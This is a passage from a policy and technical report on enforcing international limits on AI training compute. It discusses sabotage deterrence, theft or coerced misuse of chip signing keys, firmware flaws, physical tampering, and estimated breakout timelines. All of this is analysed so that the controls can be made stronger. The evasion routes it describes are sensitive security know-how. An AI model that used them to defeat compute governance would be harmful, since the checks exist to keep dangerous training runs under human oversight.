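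The same loss could be more dangerous with chips. Suppose a strike destroys 90,000 of a site's 100,000 chips and the host bars inspectors from the ruins. The other parties would have to treat 10,000 chips as missing, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Iran would have to enrich its uranium further and build a weapon, but the surviving chips would need only electricity, cooling and a network. An attacker would therefore have to get inspectors back into the site as well as hit the building.

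### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that great powers can already deter one another in this way, even without an agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. A state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance could spy on the project, sabotage it covertly, attack it openly with cyber weapons and finally bomb its data centres. A government that expected this response would have little reason to seek dominance. The paper recommends that states explain these escalating responses in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

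Critics doubt that a state would know when to attack, because AI improves in many small steps and none of them is an obvious signal. A consolidated regime would help by setting a numerical limit and providing inspectors to check compliance. Detection also doesn't have to be certain to deter a host, which might be unwilling to risk a site worth billions of dollars even with a 50% chance of escaping notice.

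But a policy of striking on suspicion would endanger honest states. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of the years when it cheats and 10% of the years when it doesn't. Each year would then carry a 4.5% chance of a true alarm and a 9.5% chance of a false one. About two alarms in three would be false, so a government that bombed after every alarm would usually destroy lawful computing. Challenge inspections could reduce the errors if the accused state let the inspectors in.

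The danger of escalation is hardest to dismiss when the host has nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria without fearing a nuclear response, but neither the United States nor China could assume it was safe from one if it attacked the other. Supporters of MAIM can reply that sabotage would usually start well below the level of an air strike. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly created. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the end of 2009. The software did not become publicly known until June 2010. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.

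Secrecy makes sabotage less likely to start a war but also makes it less useful as a warning. Hardware faults interrupt large training runs so often that operators might mistake sabotage for another fault, and the host government would then learn nothing about its rival's resolve. Operators might also blame a rival for ordinary faults. To be deterred, the host government has to know that someone is attacking it and why, but it may then feel obliged to respond.

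A host could also bury its data centres. The United States dropped 12 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, which lay deep inside a mountain. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the whole campaign delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Supporters of MAIM can answer that burying a large data centre takes years and attracts attention, so rivals could object, or attack, before it was finished. They would then have to risk war over a building site long before anyone had trained a forbidden model. A consolidated regime could ban underground sites, but Article V of the MIRI draft does not.

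Finally, if data centres are vulnerable, whichever side strikes first might gain an advantage. Suppose two countries have ten sites each, and an attack on a site has an 80% chance of destroying it. If one country attacked all of the other's sites, it would still have ten and its victim would have two on average. The attacker would keep this lead only if the victim did not respond in kind, and destroying data centres, unlike destroying missile silos, leaves the victim's missiles intact. If the victim retaliated equally well, each country would have about two sites and neither would have gained an advantage.

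A government would be most tempted to strike first if it expected its victim to hesitate. If the victim took eight days to respond, a single surviving site with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of GPT-5's size in that time. An attacker might also find a pretext under the MIRI draft by claiming that its victim was about to cheat.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada to avoid a bombing campaign. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, American staff would destroy their equipment as they left so that China could not capture it, and Chinese staff in Canada would do the same. Each country would then fall back on a reserve of chips kept in "cold storage". The two governments would agree beforehand to keep these reserves small and roughly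 proportional to each country's computing power before the deal.

The locations are supposed to make the owner's choice easier. If the data centres stood deep inside American territory, the United States might hope to defend them, and China would have to fight for them, strike them from a distance or leave them alone. In Mongolia the United States could not hope to hold them, so it would lose nothing by destroying what China was about to take. Scher and colleagues mention a milder version, in which parties put important AI infrastructure in other countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

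Forethought's doubt that a government would accept such enormous losses applies to self-destruction too. At $50 billion per gigawatt, wrecking 20 gigawatts of data centres would cost a country $1 trillion. A president might delay the order in the hope of a settlement, and Chinese troops could arrive first. The AI Futures Project proposes making the demolition so reliable that trying to seize the chips would only destroy them. If both governments believed that, neither would have a reason to try.

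With demolition that reliable, a false alarm, a disloyal employee or an intruder in the control system could destroy lawful computing worth billions of dollars, and the owner might mistake an accident for an attack. Requiring several people to approve the order would reduce this risk but give invading troops more time. A country that secretly kept more chips in reserve than it had declared would also gain by letting the deal collapse, so inspectors would have to count the reserves as carefully as the data centres in Mongolia and Canada.

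## Assessing theft or misuse of signing keys

In a dispersed regime, a host already has the chips on its territory, so it does not need to storm a data centre or hide chips from a count. It can remove the chips' limits by stealing a signing key, getting the rightful holder to misuse one, or misusing a key it holds itself.

### What each key controls

The key that signs firmware gives its holder the most control, because firmware governs everything else the chip does. A manufacturer can divide this control between a root key, which it seldom uses, and intermediate keys, which the root key authorises to sign the firmware. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of the hardware that protects keys in vehicles, describes this arrangement in modern cars and notes that a thief with the private keys could spread malicious but validly signed firmware across a whole fleet.

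A key that signs licences has narrower power. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licensing scheme that needs only a firmware update. Each licence allows one chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, rather than days. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100, at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, would use up in a little over six days. The chip checks the signature and confirms that it hasn't used the licence before, then counts down and stops at zero. Petrie estimated that the scheme could be added within a year to chips already sold if they have certain security features, which Nvidia's documentation suggests the H100 has.

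In this design, the licence key is only as secure as the firmware key. The chip checks the regulator's signature against a public key stored in the firmware, and the chipmaker signs the firmware. Anyone with the chipmaker's key could therefore sign firmware that accepts a different regulator's licences or needs no licence at all. Petrie would rather not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity, but this design still gives them a key that can override the regulator's.

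*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes removing that weakness by building into each new chip thousands of small circuits that check licences independently. The regulator's public key would be part of each circuit, so new firmware could not replace it. But if someone stole the matching signing key, the regulator couldn't replace the public key either, unless the designers had built in spares.

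Attestation keys have a much smaller reach, because each chip has its own, and a thief who extracted one could impersonate only that chip. The manufacturer's master credential is more dangerous, because it is used to certify all the chips' keys. It would not remove the controls on any chip, but a host that had it could report missing chips as present or altered chips as normal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the FlexHEG study, suggests that every party that monitors production should publish its own table of the chips' public keys. Outsiders could then compare the tables, and a forger would have to get the same false entry into all of them.

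| Key | Likely holder | What a thief could do | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root firmware key | Chipmaker | Approve firmware without limits | Every chip that trusts it |
| Intermediate firmware key | Chipmaker | Approve firmware without limits | The chip models it covers |
| Licence key | Regulator, chipmaker or group of states | Issue unlimited licences | Every chip that accepts it |
| Attestation master key | Chipmaker | Vouch for missing or altered chips | Every chip the maker certifies |
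| One chip's attestation key | The chip itself | Impersonate that chip | One chip |

A regulator can limit how many chips a stolen licence key unlocks by using different keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie recommends. Suppose a country has a million H100s. With ten keys, a thief who stole one could unlock 100,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours. With 1,000 keys, the thief could unlock only 1,000 chips, and the same run would take 12 days. Using more keys doesn't help if the regulator keeps them all in the same vault, because one breach could then unlock all million chips.

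### From a stolen key to freed chips

A stolen key doesn't unlock any chips until someone uses it to sign firmware or licences and loads them onto the chips. A thief without AI chips would have to sell the key or give it to someone who has them. A host already has that access, because its operators install firmware and licences during ordinary maintenance. It doesn't need an internet connection either, because licences can arrive by any channel, including a storage device carried in by hand.

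The licence key is quicker to use than the firmware key, because a thief only has to fill in and sign small files, whereas using the firmware key also requires working firmware with the limits removed. In Petrie's off-switch design, stealing finished licences would be useless, because each circuit generates a fresh random number and accepts only a licence made for that number. A thief with the licence key could sign a licence for each new number for as long as the chips lasted.

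Loading the firmware takes little time compared with seizing a site. If operators can update and restart 5,000 chips an hour, they would finish 100,000 in 20 hours. They could then complete a training run of GPT-5's size about eight and a half days after starting the updates, although a cautious host would first test the firmware on a few chips. A host that seized a foreign-run site might need between nine days and four months just to start training. The dispersed regime also leaves large data centres intact, so the freed chips would already have the fast connections that training needs.

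Foreign inspectors might notice the altered firmware if they compared it with a list of official versions, as Nvidia's attestation service does. The altered version would not be on that list, even with a valid signature. But the check is useless if the firmware can misreport its version, or if the host also has the attestation master key. The host might also claim that the chips had broken down and stop reporting on them.

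### How people discovered past thefts

No one has publicly reported a theft of the keys that control AI chips. The nearest evidence comes from companies that lost other kinds of keys.

RSA, an American security company, made tokens that displayed changing codes for logging in to computers. In 2011 intruders stole the secrets from which the tokens calculated those codes. Tens of millions of people used the tokens at the time, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry into a later theft. RSA announced the attack on 17 March but did not offer to replace tokens widely until 6 June, after someone had used the stolen data to try to break into the defence company Lockheed Martin. RSA's parent company put the cost of its response at $66 million for that quarter.

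Some chip designs would create a target similar to RSA's secrets, although those were not signing keys. Petrie suggests adding circuits that share a secret with the regulator, in case quantum computers eventually break ordinary signatures. The regulator would need a list of every chip's secrets, which a thief could copy all at once. Each chip would also contain other kinds of circuit, so the list alone should not be enough to unlock a chip.

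DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the breach, found that an intruder had reached all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module meant to prevent copying, but the intruder could use the module to sign false certificates whenever a key was active, without copying the key.

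DigiNotar detected the intrusion, revoked the false certificates it knew of and thought it had contained the damage. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticizes the company for not promptly telling customers or the authorities. The intruder had tampered with the logs, so nobody could establish how many other false certificates existed. The only safe course was to distrust every certificate from the affected servers, including the genuine ones. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September 2011, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. A chipmaker with unreliable signing records would face the same choice, and distrusting everything it had signed would harm its honest customers.

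In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and published two certificates, with their private keys, that the company had used to sign Windows software. Nvidia's chips use different keys to check firmware. Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them. Within days, researchers found malicious programs carrying Nvidia's signature.

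The Microsoft key behind the 2023 intrusion was also overdue for retirement. Microsoft created it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys still in use. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board links to China, used the key to forge login credentials. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw elsewhere in Microsoft's systems made it valid for organisations too. The group could then enter almost any mailbox on the service, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

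Investigators never established how the group got the key. Microsoft considered 46 explanations, including an insider present when the key was created and the use of a quantum computer. It publicly named one as the most probable, then realised it had no evidence for it, and took about six months to correct the statement.

| Theft | How long it went unnoticed | Who noticed | How long the remedy took |
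|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | RSA says it caught the attack in progress | RSA | 81 days from announcement to the wide offer of new tokens |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 9 days from the first false certificate, 49 days for the Google one | DigiNotar, then a user in Iran | 4 days from the user's report to blocking the remaining certificates |
| Nvidia, 2022 | About a week, according to the thieves | Nvidia | No single date, since each computer needed new settings |
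| Microsoft, 2023 | At least 31 days of misuse, with the date of theft unknown | US State Department | 9 days from the first suspicion to invalidating the key |

The 31 days are a minimum, since Microsoft's standard logs covered only 30 days and the misuse may have begun earlier. The State Department noticed the misuse through an alert its own staff had written, using a log it paid extra for. If the group took the key when it broke into Microsoft's network in 2021, as Microsoft once suggested, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

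In the Dutch and Microsoft cases, people outside the company noticed because somebody was using the keys against them. Iranian users saw browser warnings, and American officials saw strange activity in their mailboxes. A host that uses a stolen key on its own chips, in its own buildings, has no such victims, so discovery would depend on attestation, inspections or informants. An assessor should therefore expect a theft of chip keys to stay hidden longer than those thefts did. The known cases probably understate the usual delay too, because they exclude undiscovered thefts.

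The remedies were quickest where the key holder controlled the machines that accepted the key. Microsoft could invalidate its key on its own servers, whereas RSA had to send new tokens to customers. MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, faced a harder problem in 2023, when criminals published its keys after a ransomware attack. The security company Binarly found that the leaked keys included ones for checking firmware at start-up on 116 MSI products, whose processors had the matching public keys permanently built in. AI chips in a hostile state would present the same difficulty, and their owner would not want the repair.

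More recently, a company replaced its keys without waiting for proof of theft. The American network-equipment maker F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed intruder had long had access to some of its systems, and announced this 67 days later. F5 replaced its signing keys and certificates even though it reported no evidence that the intruder had altered its software. The equivalent decision would be much more burdensome for a holder of chip keys, since every honest owner would have to update too.

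### When the rightful holder misuses the key

A government with authority over a key holder can order it to sign. On 16 February 2016, an American judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple would have had to write special software and sign it so that the phone would accept it. The company publicly refused, and the government dropped the case six weeks later because it had found another way in. No higher court decided whether the government could compel the signature.

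Secret orders are harder to resist. In 2013 a federal court ordered Ladar Levison, the owner of the email service Lavabit, to surrender its encryption keys, and barred him from telling his customers about the order. He eventually handed over the keys and closed the service. A chipmaker that received a similar order could hardly close, and its government might need only one signature, on firmware without the usual limits. A few national data centres could run that firmware while everyone else kept using the official version.

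An employee might do the same for money, out of conviction or under threat. Petrie treats an insider who produces modified firmware as a threat equal to theft of the key. Key holders can require two people to be present for every signature and keep a record that neither can alter. DigiNotar's keys needed smartcards to activate them, but the company could not give investigators records of when staff had used the cards. Such precautions are much weaker against a government, which can give orders to both employees and their auditor.

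States that hold keys under an international agreement could cheat by double signing, or approving one version of the rules in public and another in secret. Aarne and Petrie show how this might happen. In their basic scheme, every member of a small group of approvers must sign each new set of rules, which might last three months. If they can't agree on the next set, fewer of them can extend the current one, so that a diplomatic dispute doesn't stop the chips.

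Suppose the approvers lower the largest permitted run from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and any one of them can sign an extension of the old rules. One state approves the new limit in public and secretly extends the old one for 10,000 of its own chips. Those chips cannot detect that newer rules exist, and they could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. The state gains only what the old rules allowed, so double signing is most useful just after the approvers tighten the rules sharply. A state could gain a shorter advantage without a secret signature by installing the new rules later than everyone else.

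Aarne and Petrie offer three partial remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder for approvers to collude, but it also lets a few of them hold the whole system hostage by refusing to sign. Chips could attest which version they run and block a return to an older one, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre. Approvers could also keep their keys in devices that number every signature and block conflicting ones, but this idea needs more research.

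An honest holder would struggle to clear itself of suspicion. It can prove that it signed a version by showing the signature, but *Technical Options* points out that proving it did not sign another would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. If the holder had secretly copied the key at the start, that evidence would be incomplete without anyone else knowing.

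A public log of firmware would help more than promises. After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers began requiring certificates to appear in public logs, where website owners can look for false ones. Since 2024, Apple has used a similar approach for some of its AI servers, and iPhones send data to those servers only if their software appears in a public log. If AI chips accepted only logged firmware, a state could not use a second version without publishing it. Several rival states would have to keep copies of the log, and their experts would have to read each entry closely enough to recognise a hidden exemption.

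### Power over other countries' chips

A sole holder of the licence key could stop everyone else's chips while its own kept running. With licences like the one in Petrie's example, chips in continuous use would stop in about a week, unless their owners had saved up licences. The holder could restore them just as easily, which makes the power useful for coercion. It could demand concessions in an unrelated trade dispute, or delay one country's renewals and blame a technical fault.

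The danger would be greatest if the key holder had first secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie consider an approver that does this and then refuses to sign updates for others. If two rivals had 500,000 chips each, the honest one would lose the use of all of its chips, and the violator would not have to build or attack anything. The honest rival could recover by breaking the controls on its own chips, but it might not have prepared to do so.

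National licence keys would confine this power to each country's own territory but would not remove it. A government could refuse licences to an opposition newspaper, a university or a company that had displeased it. Aarne and Petrie describe a milder control, in which chips work only near authorised servers. Whoever ran the servers could exclude a whole region but could not single out one owner's chips within it.

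FlexHEG chips could fall back on permanent baseline rules, which offer some protection because small computations could continue whatever the key holders decided. *Technical Options* warns that because these rules are permanent, nobody could fix a security flaw in them without the owners' cooperation. Generous rules would also make it hard for the key holders to enforce the limits, while very restrictive ones would protect hardly anybody.

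Past experience suggests that buyers would take these dangers seriously. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency encryption device with built-in access for American officials. The government proposed it in 1993 and split each chip's key between two agencies so that neither could unlock it alone. But both agencies belonged to the same government, and the plan failed within a few years. A state asked to accept foreign control over its AI chips would similarly care more about whether one of its own agencies held part of the key than about how many agencies shared it.

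### How many signatures to require

A chip can require signatures from several key holders before it accepts firmware or a licence. In a k-of-n scheme, it accepts once k of the n holders have provided valid signatures. Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but also makes it easier for a missing or unwilling holder to block approval.

Every row of the table below except the first assumes five holders. Each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and a separate 5% chance of being absent when its signature is needed. These figures are illustrative.

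| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge approval | Chance that absent holders block approval |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

Under the unanimous scheme, a thief must compromise all five holders to forge approval, which has a probability of 0.05^5. Legitimate approval requires all five to be present, which has a probability of 0.95^5, or 77%. If approval requires only three of the five holders, the probability of forgery is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five holders are compromised.

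The second row matters because Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip. That would protect countries from a hostile key holder, since all the states would have to agree to disable anyone's chips. But a thief would need only the least secure of the five keys. The chance of forgery would be 23%, more than four times as high as with a single holder.

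Requiring every key holder to sign is easier to tolerate for rule changes than for licences. If one holder is absent, a delayed rule change leaves the old rules in force for a while, but a delay to a licence that every chip needs each week stops computing everywhere. This supports requiring all the holders to sign new rules and a majority to sign routine extensions, as in the scheme Aarne and Petrie propose, although this arrangement also makes double signing possible.

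Great powers are unlikely to accept a three-of-five scheme for the rules themselves. A state with one of the five keys could not stop the other four from approving firmware that slowed the type of chip it mainly uses. It would need three keys to have a veto. The United States and China are more likely to insist that both sign everything. At the same rates, a thief would then have a 0.25% chance of being able to forge approval, and there would be a 9.75% chance that at least one of the two was unavailable, not counting deliberate refusals.

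Holders also have to guard against losing their keys. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of a licence key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it, and recommends keeping backups in different places. But each backup gives thieves another target. If a key is kept in two vaults, each with a 5% chance of theft, the chance that it is stolen rises to almost 10%. A three-of-five scheme needs fewer backups, because the chips can keep running after two keys are lost.

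The advantage of shared signing also shrinks if holders keep the same keys for years. Suppose the 5% is an annual risk. If all five holders replace their keys every year, a thief has about a 1% chance over ten years of having three valid keys at once. If they never replace them, the chance rises to 32%, because stolen keys stay valid while the thief collects more. Microsoft's seven-year-old key suggests that even a well-funded holder may fail to replace its keys. A thief who had three valid keys even once might also be able to keep signing firmware, because an update can change which holders' signatures the chip will accept in future.

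All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. If they buy the same equipment, one flaw could expose them all. In 2017 researchers discovered that a widely used security chip from the German company Infineon generated weak keys. That November Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards, although each card had its own key. If there is a 1% chance that a shared supplier exposes all five holders, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1% when three signatures are required, and from 0.00003% to 1% when all five are. Requiring all five signatures instead of three would then add almost no protection.

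Holders may also share the software that shows them what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves compromised an outside supplier whose software the approvers relied on, and tricked them into signing a disguised transfer without stealing their keys. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit discovered the theft the same day, but the money was already gone.

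Five governments could all make the same mistake if one company wrote the firmware and explained it to them. To avoid this, each government would have to examine the source code, build the firmware on its own equipment and check that its result matched the others' before signing. This could take weeks for a complicated update, and in the meantime every chip would keep running the old version, with any flaw the update was meant to fix.

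## Assessing firmware flaws and physical tampering

Even if every signing key stays safe, a control can also fail because a firmware flaw lets an owner escape the limits or because someone physically alters the chip. A firmware flaw can disable the limits on every chip of the same model at once, but the chipmaker may be able to fix it with an update. Physical tampering works only on chips that someone has in hand, takes work on each one and may leave traces, but no update can undo it.

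### Flaws that an update can repair, and flaws that it can't

Most firmware sits in memory that the chipmaker can rewrite. When the chipmaker learns of a flaw, it writes, signs and distributes a corrected version. An owner who benefits from the flaw will not want to install the correction. Key holders could enforce CNAS's requirement of up-to-date firmware by issuing new licences only to chips running the corrected version. A chip with the old version would then stop working when its licence ran out.

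This works on owners who have put off the update but haven't yet used the flaw. If the flaw lets an owner run different firmware, that firmware can ignore both the update and the licence. A host could load such firmware onto 100,000 chips in 20 hours, at the rate assumed earlier for a stolen key. A repair that took two weeks to write and test would be too late for those chips.

It therefore matters a great deal who finds the flaw first. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as intended. They think proving this for every component is probably infeasible but may be worthwhile for those most critical to security.

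A flaw in the first instructions a chip runs is much worse. Manufacturers build these instructions permanently into the silicon so that attackers cannot replace them, but this also prevents repairs. In April 2018 researchers disclosed such a flaw in the Nvidia processor inside the Nintendo Switch, a games console. It let owners run software that Nintendo had not approved. Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by then, and it could correct the flaw only in new ones, which began to appear that summer. An AI chip with such a flaw would stay vulnerable until its owner replaced it, and a host that wanted to escape the controls would keep the chip.

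Using several chip designs would limit the damage from any one flaw. If 100,000 chips were divided equally among four unrelated designs, one flaw would free 25,000 of them from their controls, and a training run the size of GPT-5's would take 30 days instead of 7.6. A run of 10^24 FLOP would still take only 11 hours. O'Gara and colleagues add that owners replace AI chips every two or three years, which disrupts attacks if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last. An agreement could weaken that protection, because owners barred from training larger models have less reason to buy new chips.

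### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest commercial precedent is a limit that Nvidia put on its graphics cards when cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards meant for video games. The GeForce RTX 3060, released on 25 February 2021, detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half, while games ran normally. Nvidia said that the processor, the firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) checked one another to prevent owners from removing the limit.

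On some cards the limit lasted less than three weeks. In mid-March Nvidia mistakenly published a test version of the driver that removed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and the cards it had sold still accepted them. It could prevent this only on cards shipped from mid-May, which required a newer driver.

Nvidia extended the limiter to other models that May, and within a few months mining software had recovered part of the lost speed. Lapsus$, the group that stole Nvidia's certificates in February 2022, demanded that the company remove the limiter. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most models, just over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale. Ethereum stopped rewarding miners that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose. In October users reported that Nvidia's latest driver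 did not apply it.

An operating licence might resist attack for longer than Nvidia's mining limiter did. Petrie expects the licence to be simpler because it doesn't have to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing, and estimated in 2024 that a firmware version would take three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust. Governments would also have more reason to invest in a licence than Nvidia had to invest in the limiter, because Nvidia had little to lose if it failed. But the miners who attacked the limiter were trying to earn more from their cards, and a state would have far more money and expertise. Unlike the miners, though, a state in an agreement might fear inspectors.

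The March mistake is harder to dismiss because it required no attacker. Chipmakers need test versions with some restrictions switched off, and accidentally releasing a validly signed one could do as much harm as a stolen key. Key holders could reduce the risk by signing test versions with a separate key that only a few laboratory chips accept.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security has mostly protected a chip's user from outsiders, but in a dispersed regime the most likely attacker is the owner. In October 2025, Intel and AMD acknowledged that researchers with physical access to their recent server processors could forge attestations, but said the products were not designed to resist such attacks. A RAND report quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

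CNAS classifies adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. Minimally adversarial attackers, such as a company trying to avoid a reporting rule, spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. Covertly adversarial attackers, such as a state cheating on an agreement, spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial attackers spend very heavily and don't care who knows. A host could switch from covert to open in a day by expelling the inspectors.

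These levels determine which defence is good enough. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector quickly see that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. A tamper-respondent chip reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its own keys. A tamper-proof chip would defeat every relevant attacker, but nobody has shown that an AI chip can be made tamper-proof. Ansari argues that governments don't need tamper-proof chips. For companies and criminals, tampering only has to cost more than compliance. For states, which have the best laboratories, tampering has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as tampering with the IAEA's seals does.

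Ansari's argument depends on the claim that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one. It also assumes that inspectors still have access and that the host fears what they will report. Once a host openly breaks the agreement, tamper evidence is useless, and only the difficulty of altering the chips slows the host down.

### Enclosures and chips that disable themselves

The most familiar defence is a sealed enclosure around a chip or a whole server. Sensors inside could monitor a fine electrical mesh, or send out radio waves and check for changes in the reflections. If they detect an intrusion, the device could delete the key it needs to start, as some commercial security modules already do. It could also disable itself permanently by blowing tiny fuses or destroying its circuits with heat.

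Sensors need electricity, so an enclosure could be vulnerable in storage or transit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries, or enclosures that need no power while the chip is off. Each enclosure has slight physical differences from manufacturing, and a device could calculate its key from them. Damaging the enclosure would change these differences, so the device could no longer reproduce the key.

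AI chips are difficult to seal in a tamper-proof enclosure because they give off hundreds of watts of heat, and both the cooling system and the fast connections between chips must pass through the barrier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes building an affordable enclosure that meets these requirements as an unsolved challenge, and reports only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. The enclosure would also prevent technicians from opening a faulty device to repair it.

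False alarms would be expensive at a large site. If each chip's sensors wrongly detected an intrusion once in 100 years on average, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or almost three a day. If the response destroyed the chip, replacements would cost about $31 million a year at the mid-2025 price of an H100. A milder response, such as shutting the chip down until an inspector restarts it, would save the hardware but require an inspector for every false alarm.

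A host could also hide tampering by blaming faulty sensors for the loss of several hundred chips it had ruined while learning to open them. Aarne and Petrie therefore want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that each device record when it was on and off, so that an owner would have to explain any gap long enough for tampering.

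Rival states would have to trust the enclosure as well as the chip inside it. Experts can check firmware and a processor's logical design fairly rigorously after someone else has written them, but the science of physical defences is less developed. Aarne and Petrie reject having blocs build each other's guarantee processors, but think blocs could build each other's enclosures, since each would want its rival's enclosure to be hard to open. Alternatively, each bloc could contribute one layer of a nested enclosure.

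### Thousands of small off-switches

An enclosure protects a chip with a single boundary, so an attacker who crosses it undetected has defeated the protection. Petrie's embedded off-switches, the licence-checking circuits mentioned with licence keys, would spread the control across the chip. Each circuit performs a small but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and counts down its own licence allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Without an allowance, the circuit stops working and the chip's results become useless.

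Defenders usually have to protect everything because attackers need only one weakness. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this by forcing an attacker to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Suppose an attacker has to disable every circuit and has a 99.9% chance of doing so harmlessly each time. Then 37% of chips would survive if each had 1,000 circuits, but only about one in 22,000 would survive if each had 10,000.

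That calculation assumes each circuit is a separate obstacle, but a mistake in their shared design would appear in all 10,000, and no update could correct it. Petrie would therefore mix several designs in each chip, including some that need no random numbers and some that use no cryptography.

Petrie estimates that each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts this estimate because smartcards and payment terminals have needed considerable extra circuitry to resist attack. The objection may not be decisive, because some of that circuitry protects stored secrets and Petrie's main design stores none. Even if each circuit were five times as large, 10,000 would take up only 2.5% of the chip.

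Time is a bigger obstacle, since nobody can add the circuits to a finished chip. Ansari classifies hardware off-switches as technically plausible ideas with no working prototype.

### Oversight of production

Ansari considers tampering during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it could introduce a weakness into a whole production run without anyone having to alter chips one by one. Such a weakness would be as widespread as a firmware flaw and as hard to repair as altered hardware.

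Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of protection for the guarantee processors in FlexHEG devices. Representatives of each major bloc would be present at the factories, and some machines might need an international official's authorisation to make anything other than the approved design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor at a randomly chosen facility. Inspectors would then take about one in 1,000 finished devices for extensive testing, and photograph the circuits of at least some of these in detail to compare them with the approved design.

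Customers would also receive a random selection of devices. Suppose a state secretly weakened 1,000 chips in a batch of 100,000 and then bought a tenth of the batch. It would get only about 100 of the weakened chips, which would take 117 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. The other 900 or so would go to customers who might discover the weakness.

These checks are much better at finding chips that differ from the approved design than at finding a weakness in the design itself. Such a weakness would be in every chip, so every photograph would match the approved design. Only a review of the design could reveal it, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that hidden changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex. Aarne and Petrie expect that even imperfect oversight would make the factory a less attractive target than chips already in use. Nobody has tested this, but they propose testing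 it by rewarding intelligence agencies for trying to compromise the production process.

### How long chip-by-chip tampering would take

Once chips have left a well-supervised factory, the speed of a breakout depends on how many the host can alter each day. Suppose it frees r chips a day and puts each one to work immediately. After t days it has rt chips, which have been working for half that time on average. Together they have performed r × f × t² ÷ 2 FLOP, where f is now the useful FLOP per chip per day, about 8.6 × 10^19 for an H100. Setting this equal to C, the size of the run, gives:

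t = √(2C ÷ (r × f))

| Chips freed each day | 10^24 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 days | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 15 days | 124 days | 340 days |
| 1,000 | 5 days | 39 days | 108 days |

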